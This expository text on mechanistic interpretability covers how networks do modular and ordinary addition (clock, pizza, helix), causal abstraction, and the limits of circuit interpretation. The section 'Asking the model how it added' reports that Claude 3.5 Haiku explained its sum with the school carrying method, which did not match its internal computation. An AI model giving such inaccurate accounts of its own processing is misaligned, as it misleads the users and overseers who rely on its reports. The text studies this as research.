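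Li and Webb's transformers appear to apply the pattern by rotation. The activity at the end of the prompt can be pictured in a plane, with "wo" along one axis and "fe" along the other. The network takes its output from the second axis. For ABB, it leaves the activity unchanged and outputs "fe". For ABA, it rotates the activity by 90 degrees, which brings "wo" onto the second axis, and outputs "wo".

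The evidence for this comes from recordings of the model's activity, which moved along an arc when the researchers plotted it layer by layer. They also trained probes on ABA prompts to detect whether the first token of the incomplete triple was the right answer, then applied them to ABB prompts. In the first five layers, the probes responded to the token's role. In the next two, the results were mixed, and from the eighth layer on, the probes responded to whether the token was the answer. A rotation would explain these results, but rotating the activity directly and seeing the answer change would be better evidence.

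The rotation has much in common with a symbolic step. It depends on which tokens match and works in the same way whatever they are. It also fits Smolensky's scheme for combining items with roles. The activity before the rotation is roughly

wo ⊗ first + fe ⊗ second

and the rotation changes the lists for the roles while leaving the lists for "wo" and "fe" intact. This is the kind of direct operation that Chalmers had in mind in his reply to Fodor.

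Symbolic steps are supposed to be discrete, but a rotation can stop at any angle. At 45 degrees, the answer axis would hold "wo" and "fe" in equal amounts, which corresponds to neither pattern. The voltages in a desktop computer also pass through intermediate values, but its circuits push them back to one of two levels before the next step. One could test whether the networks do something similar by adding only half of the difference between the ABA and ABB averages. If later layers turned the resulting mixture into a clear case of one pattern or the other, the network would be treating the role as a discrete symbol. If the mixture persisted to the final layer, the mechanism would be closer to analogue, even though the program that prints the answer has to pick a single token.

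Touretzky and Pomerleau's stricter definition of a symbol also requires that A and B be able to form part of larger structures. A person who understands ABA can apply it when A is a whole phrase, or when each item is itself an ABA triple. There would be much better reason to say that a network uses symbols if it could do the same without separate training for each case than if it only switched between two tokens.

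## Addition inside trained networks

Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, because only the remainder after division by 12 counts. Modular addition suits researchers who want to find out exactly how a network calculates, because there are few enough possible sums to check them all. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums.

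In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of these sums until it could do nearly all the others. Each number had its own input unit, so the input did not show that 6 comes after 5. The network still arranged the numbers around circles and added them by adding angles.

### Adding with sines and cosines

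On a clock face, for example, each hour is 30 degrees further round, so 3 is at 90 degrees and 10 is at 300. If the face has a radius of 1, the cosine of the angle is the hour's height above the centre, and the sine is its distance to the right.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300° | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| 3 | 90° | 0 | 1 |

Two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

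cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 10 + 3, the cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and the sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. That is the position of 1 on the clock face. The network then gives every possible answer, at angle *z*, the score

cos(*x* + *y*) cos *z* + sin(*x* + *y*) sin *z*

which equals the cosine of the angle between the sum and that answer. So 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

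With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours would be only about 3 degrees apart. The number next to the right answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, and a little noise could put it ahead. The network uses five circles with different spacings, so a wrong answer can come close on one circle but not on all five. Consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps of 360/113 degrees apart, depending on the circle. If all five circles count equally, the right answer has a total score of 5, while the numbers on either side of it score about −2.

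Nanda and colleagues found that scores of this form accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's actual scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions in the network's activity that carry the five sines and five cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. Replacing the activity of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines didn't change its accuracy.

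### Memorising first

The network got all its training sums right early on but kept failing on new ones for thousands of passes through the training set. Then its accuracy on new sums rose steeply, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could measure how much each earlier version depended on them.

| Passes through the training sums | New sums | Change inside the network |
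|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | mostly wrong | it memorises the training sums |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | mostly wrong | the angle method forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | become right | the memorised answers fade |

During the second stage, removing the five frequencies increasingly harmed the network's answers to the training sums, so the network was already relying on those frequencies. The memorised answers remained and apparently interfered with new sums. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The angle method needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so once it could handle the training sums, weight decay gradually removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never switched to the angle method. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats memorisation and the angle method as two competing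 circuits, and hypothesises that no other circuits affect the loss much.

After 9,000 passes, the network had already formed most of a general method, but a tester who tried new sums would have concluded that it had only memorised. Li and Webb's networks showed the opposite mismatch, with accuracy levelling off long before the networks came to rely on roles.

Other researchers have since found the angle method in different kinds of network. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports it in a small transformer that had to look up the values of variables before adding them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the delay and the trigonometry in a network that produces its answers as images. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement "a robust empirical regularity" in such studies.

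### The clock and the pizza

A network can arrange numbers in a circle without adding their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed so that every position got the same weight. Both learnt to answer every sum correctly, but by their account only the first added the angles, a method they call the clock.

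The second network took the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre, in the direction the hour hand points at half past twelve. The midpoints of 11 and 2 and of 6 and 7 lie on the same line, and all three pairs add up to 1 on the clock. Each answer has its own line, and the network has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

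The midpoint's angle is half the angle of the answer, possibly plus half a turn, so the network has to double it. It can approximate this with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Ordinary neurons can easily produce absolute values, while the clock method requires multiplying one input by the other, which attention makes possible.

The pizza method has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. More generally, the further apart two numbers are on the circle, the closer their midpoint is to the centre and the lower the score of the right answer:

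- clock: cos(*x* + *y* − *z*)
- pizza: |cos((*x* − *y*)/2)| × cos(*x* + *y* − *z*)

The clock formula always gives 1 for the right answer, but the pizza formula gives 0.97 for 6 + 7 and only 0.26 for 10 + 3. The network makes up for this by using several circles, since two numbers that are far apart on one circle can be closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, it got only 32.8 per cent of sums right, and it failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart.

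They used this difference to define a measurement called distance irrelevance. It is close to 0 if the right answer's score depends only on the distance between the two inputs, and close to 1 if that distance doesn't matter. A second measurement compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The pizza method treats the inputs alike, so the two responses should be nearly identical.

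| Measurement | Ordinary attention (clock) | Fixed attention (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Similarity of responses to the two inputs | 33% | 99% |

Getting every possible sum right therefore doesn't change the odds between the two methods. The first measurement uses only the scores for the right answers, so it doesn't require access to the weights. But someone who saw only the chosen answers, as with the sealed adding machines, couldn't make it.

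When Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually, the networks switched from pizza to clock over a narrow range. Some seemed to use both at once, and many used neither. By a strict test, only about a third of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones, arranged their numbers in circles.

### Two methods or one?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a single algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from several remainders. For example, if a positive whole number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be factored like this, but each circle still narrows the answer to a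 set of candidates that lie close together on that circle. The network outputs the number that best fits all the circles. The paper shows that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and it reports finding about that many in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks.

Later that year, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks. They found that the inputs to its first layer of neurons formed a filled disc, as the midpoints in the pizza method do, instead of the single ring that the clock method would produce. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two types of attention produced very similar arrangements, and neither of Zhong and colleagues' measurements always distinguished them. The group concluded that the clock method is possible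 in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

This is good evidence against two sharply separate methods, but the networks are not identical. By Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own statistics, the two types differ very strongly on average in how similarly they respond to their two inputs. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also carry a term that depends on the sum of the inputs, as the clock method requires. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail belongs to the algorithm. The networks are strongly equivalent at the level of circles that jointly pick out an answer, but they differ, at least in degree, in how each circle combines its two inputs.

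### How language models add

Language models can also solve arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68 without writing any steps, although they learnt from ordinary text. Three studies use very different terms to describe how the models do this.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters, using numbers small enough to be a single token. Most of the computation took place in a small number of neurons in the middle and late layers. One neuron in Llama3-8B was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to a range or pattern in one of the two numbers, or to a combination of the two, such as both being odd.

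No single neuron of this kind determines the answer, but several together can. Suppose one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, a second boosts even numbers, and a third boosts numbers that leave 3 when divided by 5. All three boost 158, 168 and 178. A fourth neuron that boosts answers from 140 to 165 then puts 158 ahead. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and could assign 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. Their test was fairly lenient, since a neuron counted as matching a heuristic if the sums that most activated it overlapped by more than 60 per cent with the sums the heuristic covers.

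In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark describe models representing whole numbers in an arrangement like a helix, a coil that climbs steadily as it turns. If one turn covers ten numbers, 26, 36 and 46 lie directly above one another, so the angle gives the last digit and the height gives the number's size. The models combine turns of several lengths, including 2, 5, 10 and 100.

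Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the model's activity for 80 per cent of the numbers, used it to calculate the activity for the other 20 per cent, and inserted the result into the model. This worked better than a standard method of simplifying the activity, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. Removing the helix from a layer harmed addition about as much as removing the whole layer. The helix was not enough for some other tasks with numbers, so the models must store more about a number than its position on the helix.

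*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. One path in the model estimates the size of the sum, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The two paths then combine to give 95. The estimate only has to narrow the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, because exactly one of them ends in 5.

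If the estimate was too far off, the model would answer 85 or 105. An error of exactly 10 looks like a lost carry, but a poor estimate could also make the answer 10 too high, or cause an error of 10 in a sum with no carries.

### The same neurons described three ways

These accounts are mostly compatible. The height of a helix would provide an estimate of size, and its ten-number turn would provide an exact last digit. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also connected the circles to individual neurons in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, they asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and found 28 neurons in one layer that contribute to the answer. The same neurons also add ordinary numbers and count forward in hours and weekdays.

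The neurons form groups that correspond to circles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the AI research company where several of the researchers work, goes through 6 + 8 one circle at a time. The sum, 14, falls at 0 on the circle of 2 and at 4 on the circles of 5 and 10. The larger circles distinguish 14 from 4 and 24, and the smaller ones help separate it from 13 and 15, which are very close to it on the circle of 100.

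Each neuron in the circle-of-5 group pushes the model's activity in a particular direction on the circle, and together the pushes point to the correct remainder. Viewed alone, one neuron in the group looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics because it combines two conditions in questions about time: whether the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and whether the number of hours to add leaves 1 when divided by 5. A neuron in the circle-of-100 group can similarly look like a detector for a range of answers because it is active over one long stretch of the circle.

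To test this account, Feucht and colleagues switched off the 28 neurons, which reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the other neurons of this kind in the same layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. When the researchers inserted activity from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, not "February". It therefore seems to convert August to 8, add 6, and only later turn 14 into a month.

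Sometimes 114 also became more likely. 14 and 114 have the same position on all six circles, because 100 is a multiple of every circle's length, so the model must use something else to distinguish them in ordinary addition, possibly the height of the helix.

The model also arranges the names of the months in a circle of 12, but it doesn't seem to add by moving around this circle. The researchers couldn't find the circle at the stage where the model adds, only at a later stage, where it prepares its answer. As with a successful probe, finding a suitable arrangement inside a network doesn't show that the network calculates with it.

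Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons form one procedure. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circles play a part but see them as one piece of a more complicated mechanism, with no single algorithm behind it. They tested a model from the same family as the one Feucht and colleagues studied, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. They also covered four operations and numbers up to 1,000, while Feucht and colleagues mainly studied sums of numbers up to 100. The strongest evidence for a single procedure is that when Feucht and colleagues set all the circles to a new sum, the model's answer moved to the corresponding month. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, which suggests that other parts of the model also affect the answer.

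Later studies have added evidence but have not settled this question. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that further training of the same Llama model sharpened circles it already had. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests whether the same neurons serve equations, word problems and computer code. It cites earlier work in which a few attention connections were enough for plain sums but not for word problems or code. Feucht and colleagues warn that their mechanism may not exist in other models. The largest open model in any of these studies has 70 billion parameters.

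### Asking the model how it added

Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. But when they asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation described the method children learn at school: adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

The mismatch isn't surprising. The model's training text contains many explanations of carrying, so learning to predict that text teaches the model to explain sums as people do. Training also adjusts the weights that help it predict the answers to sums, but it includes no examples that describe those weights. If the model would say it carried no matter how it computed the sum, its saying so is not evidence that it did.

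One such case shows that a model's report of its method can be false, but not that every report is. Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. Columns and carries written out beforehand might produce it, but they don't show how the model gets each single-digit sum, such as 6 + 9 = 15.

### Neither symbols nor a shortcut

The angle method doesn't fit the usual opposition between following a symbolic rule and taking a shortcut. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the network as representing numbers by rotations and composing them. Rotations combine exactly as numbers do under modular addition, so turning by 5 steps and then by 7 always has the same effect as turning by 12. The method therefore works for every pair of numbers, whereas BERT's rule-counting shortcut worked only on some sets of logic problems.

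Like the ruler box, the network is an analogue mechanism. Its steps are continuous, so it isn't following symbolic rules either. Its sines and cosines are approximate, but choosing the highest-scoring answer removes small errors, much as rounding to the nearest mark does on a ruler. A procedure can therefore be general without having discrete steps, as the angle method is, or have discrete steps without being general, like a table of all 12,769 answers.

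Its generality is limited, however, because the network that adds modulo 113 has no input unit for 113, and a larger modulus would require new units and more training. The carrying rule works for numbers of any length without new parts. Language models also have to carry when a number is too long for one token. To add 358,267 and 104,900 in blocks of three digits, a model has to find that 267 + 900 leaves 167 modulo 1,000 and carries 1, so the first block is 358 + 104 + 1.

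How a program divides numbers into tokens can also affect which method a network learns. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), networks trained from scratch on addition develop circles when the numbers span several tokens, because each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000. When every number is a single token, several strategies work, and whether circles appear depends on the training algorithm and on chance. A network that used angles to add within each token would still need to pass a carry between tokens, so it would be a carrying box with an analogue adder in each column.

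## What opening a system can settle

A tester who opens the sealed adding machine can see at once whether it contains toothed wheels or a 200-entry table. A neural network is harder to interpret. Anyone with the weights can record or change any number it computes, but the numbers have no labels, so researchers must infer what each one does.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues set out how to make such inferences in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how trained networks compute by examining their insides. Hu and colleagues distinguish between claims that a network contains some information, claims that it uses that information, claims about what a part does, and claims about how the parts work together. Each kind of claim needs its own evidence, and neuroscientists have already encountered most of the ways these claims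 can go wrong.

### Present, used, and used for what

A successful probe shows that a system contains certain information, but not that the system uses it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one unit to a language model. The unit records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but it has no outgoing connections. A probe could read the gender from it perfectly, even though the unit has no effect on the model's behavior. Real systems also contain information they don't use for the task at hand. In people, the category of a pictured object can be read from activity across much of the visual system, but Hu and colleagues cite a study in which only some of that activity predicted how people sorted the pictures.

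A probe can also compute an answer that the network never computes. Suppose a network stores the digits 8 and 5 but never adds them. A powerful enough probe could learn to read both digits and add them itself, so getting 13 from the probe would not show whether the network can add. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, but a simple probe may miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

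An intervention tests whether the network uses the information, but the size of its effect can understate or overstate what a component contributes. When researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, later components often make up for part of the loss. If the head normally adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a later head adds 2 more than usual in its absence, the score falls by only 1. By contrast, suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops its song, but finches with permanent damage to the same region soon recover. The sudden silencing apparently disrupts other regions that depend on normal input from the silenced one, so its effect overstates that region's own contribution.

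Even an accurate measure of what removing a part does doesn't reveal the part's role. Suppose removing a lever from the carrying box makes it lose every carry. The lever may store the carry, or it may only drive the wheel that delivers it. A tester can tell which by pushing the lever into its "carry" position after the first column of 321 + 456, which has no carries. If the lever stores the carry, the box should show 787 instead of 777. The role swaps in Llama3-70B worked the same way, because the answer would have differed depending on whether a head carried a token or a role.

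The last step is to find out how the parts depend on one another. Before a mouse makes a movement it has learnt to delay, neurons on both sides of its brain show preparatory activity. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced one side, and its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. Evidently, each side can maintain the preparatory activity and restore it in the other. Someone who silenced only one side might have concluded that it hardly mattered.

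### Swapping a step in an algorithm

Causal abstraction combines these tests into a single definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends it as a safeguard against "just-so" stories about what happens inside a network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists give to children and apes. The task presents two pairs of items and asks whether the relation within the first pair is the same as the relation within the second. Two stars and two moons get the answer "yes", because both pairs match. A star with a moon and a circle with a square also get "yes", because neither pair matches. One algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables:

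- B₁ records whether the first two items are the same.
- B₂ records whether the last two items are the same.
- The answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

The following network, adapted from theirs, does the same task. Each item is a 0 or a 1, and the first layer has four units:

*p* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and *q* = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*r* = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄) and *s* = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

The sum *p* + *q* is 0 if the first two items are the same and 1 if they differ, and *r* + *s* does the same for the last two. The remaining layers compute

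max(0, |(*p* + *q*) − (*r* + *s*)| − 0.99(*p* + *q* + *r* + *s*))

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything higher means "no".

To test whether *p* and *q* together correspond to B₁, a researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies the values of *p* and *q* from the second run into the first.

| Run | *p*, *q* | *r*, *s* | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input: 0 0 and 1 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
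| Second input: 1 0 and 0 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| First input, with *p* and *q* from the second | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | yes |

She then makes the same swap in the algorithm. On the first input, B₁ is "same" and B₂ is "different". Copying B₁ from the second input changes it to "different", so B₁ and B₂ now match and the algorithm also answers "yes". If the network and the algorithm give the same answer after every such swap, *p* and *q* correspond to B₁. The usual score is the proportion of swaps on which the two answers are the same.

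Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own units. One unit might hold B₁ + B₂ and another B₁ − B₂, with 1 for "same" and 0 for "different". Neither unit corresponds to B₁, but their sum is always twice B₁. If the two units' values are plotted on a plane, rotating the axes by 45 degrees lines one up with B₁ and the other with B₂. In 2024 Geiger and other colleagues examined a network trained on the matching task and found no separate groups of units for the two variables until they rotated the activity. Their method, distributed alignment search, uses training to look for the rotation that makes the most swaps produce the right output.

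### Any network, any algorithm

Rotation is a mild way of redescribing a network, and stranger redescriptions make the definition admit cases that most people would reject. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that works out the final answer from all four items in a single step and copies it to the output. The circuit also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses this record. A researcher can take the unused record as B₁ and define B₂ as "the record agrees with the answer". Both variables then have the right values in normal use. But to change B₁ while leaving B₂ alone, she also has to change the stored answer, so the swap succeeds because she has written in the answer that the algorithm requires.

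Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is possible in general. If researchers may use any reversible mapping, however complicated, they can match any network to any algorithm for the same task under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activity.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
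- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network does the task correctly.

The second assumption lets the mapping identify the input from the activity, and the third lets it supply activity that leads to whatever answer the algorithm gives, so the mapping can act as a lookup table. The assumptions are fairly easy for a large language model to meet, though the third can fail if the model's last layers are too narrow for its vocabulary.

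Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such mappings in practice. One task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. With a flexible mapping, even language models with random weights, which could not do the task, matched the algorithm perfectly, so a perfect match was no evidence that a model used the algorithm. When the researchers allowed only rotations, a trained model came close to a perfect match, but the random ones did not.

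In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument, that every ordinary physical system implements every simple computation. As the carrying box adds 358 + 267, its state goes from "no carry" to "carry", stays at "carry" for another column, and returns to "no carry". A stone warming in the sun passes through 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees. If 10 and 13 degrees stand for "no carry" and the other two for "carry", the stone goes through the same states as the box. John Searle drew a similar conclusion about the molecules in a wall.

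David Chalmers replied that a system implements a computation only if it would also have gone through the right states on other inputs. If someone had entered 321 + 456, the box would have stayed in "no carry", but no one can enter a sum into the stone. He also required each part of a computational state to correspond to a distinct part of the physical system, and those physical parts to affect one another as the computation specifies.

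This reply answers the argument about the stone but not the 2025 theorem, because a network does respond to other inputs and the mappings preserve the effects of changing one variable at a time. Geiger and colleagues therefore consider the theorem a stronger version of the old argument. The parts of the network that the theorem matches to the algorithm are complicated mathematical combinations of activity, and Chalmers's conditions don't specify which combinations count as parts.

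### Restricting the mapping

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. There is some justification for this, since later layers can easily read information that is stored linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that the score for rotations rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did, whereas a flexible mapping scored well throughout. But they admit that they can't turn this into a principled reason for preferring linear mappings. Some small networks store information non-linearly, and linear mappings would miss it.

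Nor does linearity exclude every spurious match. Suppose a model's activity has two coordinates. The first, *g*, is 1 if the subject of the sentence is a woman and −1 if he is a man, and the model doesn't use it to choose the verb. The second, *n*, determines the verb, with 1 for "are" and −1 for "is". For "The man next to the counter", both are −1. Copying *g* = 1 from a sentence about a woman changes nothing. But a researcher can describe the same activity with *g* and a new coordinate,

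*w* = *n* − *g*

For the man, *w* is 0. If she copies *g* = 1 and holds *w* at 0, converting back gives *n* = *w* + *g* = 1, and the model writes "are". The linear mapping makes it look as if the model chooses plural verbs for women.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in a real language model, using a case nobody would take seriously. They also found a case that could have misled people. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with about 99 per cent accuracy, and an obvious hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the 1. Rotations alone had not revealed one. When the researchers followed a rotation with a linear adjustment of two coordinates, they could copy "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64. This typically changed the answer from 91 to 81, as the school method predicts.

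When the researchers removed both coordinates, however, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so this isn't conclusive by itself. But the researchers could also tie the same signal to changes other than 10, which a real carry would not allow. The result fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that this model adds such numbers with circles.

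A better safeguard is to test the mapping on cases that weren't used to find it. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues found their flexible mapping with one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low, as it would be for a table of answers.

Geiger and colleagues base their reply on generalisation. They accept that even a bizarre mapping shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping tells a researcher how to control the output, but they deny that such an implementation explains much. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by the algorithm above, she should also manage with arrows once she can tell up from down. A bizarre mapping gives no reason to expect such generalisation. They cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear mappings helped to predict whether a language model would get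 altered versions of a task right.

### Many readings of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) took one network and looked for every explanation that met the field's usual criteria. The network computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three units, small enough for the researchers to try every circuit.

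They found 85 perfect circuits, meaning circuits that still gave the right answer on all the test data with everything else deleted. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logical operation, such as "and", to each unit, and accepted an interpretation if it was consistent with the units' activity on every input. The circuits had an average of 535.8 acceptable interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

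They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for "exclusive or" and searching for groups of units that matched each algorithm's variables after every swap. They found matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

The activity of a single unit can perfectly fit more than one logical operation. Suppose the activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes "or" if a researcher counts any activity above 0 as "true", but it computes "and" if she counts only 2 as "true". To test which operation the network uses, she could set the unit to values from 0 to 2 and watch the next layer. If the next layer responded to a change from 0 to 1 but not to one from 1 to 2, the network would be using the unit as an "or".

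The total of 45,543 probably exaggerates the number of different explanations, because a circuit with one unnecessary connection counts as a separate circuit. "Exclusive or" also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added, so there are few cases on which an explanation could fail. The 159 mappings are more troubling because they passed a causal test and included two different algorithms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that mappings between a network's variables and an algorithm's are not unique.

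Larger networks had more competing interpretations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, presumably because fewer units were available for each function. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

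Choosing the smallest circuit would not solve the problem, since needing one more unit than its rival does not make an explanation obviously wrong. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could settle for explanations that predict behaviour or let people control it, or could require an explanation to pass several different tests. Moore's theorem concerned machines that no outside experiment could tell apart. Here the researchers had every weight and could make any intervention, so the remaining uncertainty was about how to describe the network, as in the dispute over clock and pizza networks.

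### A microprocessor as a test animal

Researchers can test their methods on a system that people already understand. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did this with the MOS 6502, the microprocessor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020) describes how they treated a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors as a laboratory animal, with three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its "behaviours".

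"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied many of the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that ran three video games. One experiment disabled the transistors one at a time and found some that stopped Donkey Kong but not the other two games. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might conclude that the disabled part was specialized for Donkey Kong. But a transistor is part of some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that Donkey Kong happens to need and the other games don't.

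The other methods also gave results that looked like ordinary findings about brains but did not reveal how the chip works. Jonas and Kording concluded that such methods may fail to produce real understanding "regardless of the amount of data" (quoted in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, 2021).

The study is good evidence against inferring a part's role from the behaviour that stops when the part is removed, but it leaves open whether other interventions could reveal how the chip works. An engineer who set the two inputs of an adder to every combination and recorded the outputs would soon recognise it as an adder. The difficulty is knowing which of the chip's thousands of wires to treat as the inputs, which is why Hu and colleagues say researchers should treat their choice of parts as a hypothesis. Some methods may also work better on brains than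 on chips because of differences between the two.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Qwen3-32B has 4,096 attention heads. Each can be in a circuit or out of it, so there are 2<sup>4096</sup>, or about 10<sup>1233</sup>, possible sets of heads. Nobody could test them all, but a cleverer method might find a circuit without testing every set.

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2024 that many versions of the search for a circuit are intractable, and that accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, any method that solves such a problem for every network takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that mechanistic interpretability may have fundamental limits.

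These worst-case results imply that any fast method for finding the smallest circuit must fail on some networks, but not that it will fail on the networks people train in practice. School timetabling is also intractable in general, yet schools draw up timetables every year. Trained networks may have regularities that make their circuits easier to find, though someone would have to show this.

Easier searches may also be good enough. A researcher can remove heads one at a time, restoring any whose removal changes the behaviour, until she can't remove any single head without changing it. With 4,096 heads, this takes at most about 8.4 million tests, and usually far fewer. The resulting circuit contains no head she could drop by itself, but the network may contain other circuits that produce the same behaviour, including much smaller ones. If another researcher proposes a circuit, she can test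 it on a thousand texts without any search.

### Rules that summarise

Some methods produce a simple rule without finding a circuit. A widely used one, LIME, explains a single decision by slightly changing the input many times and fitting a weighted sum to the results. For a network that approves loans, the sum might show that an applicant's income counted in her favour and her debts against her, but the network may never calculate anything like that sum. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, stress that methods like this describe how sensitive the output is to the input, not how the network produced that output.

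A summary can describe a network's answers exactly and still leave out the procedure that produces them. "Add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" predicts every correct answer of Nanda and colleagues' network, but no part of that network performs division. Berkeley and his colleagues extracted rules from bands of activity inside a network, so their rules describe more than its answers. But the rules list the features that go with each band without showing that the network checks them one by one.

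The difference matters most when a system makes mistakes. A rule for addition wouldn't lead anyone to expect that inserted activity might make Llama-3.1-8B favour 114 as well as 14, but the account in terms of circles explains it. A summary is often all a user needs, as long as she relies on it only in cases where someone has checked it.

### What full access establishes

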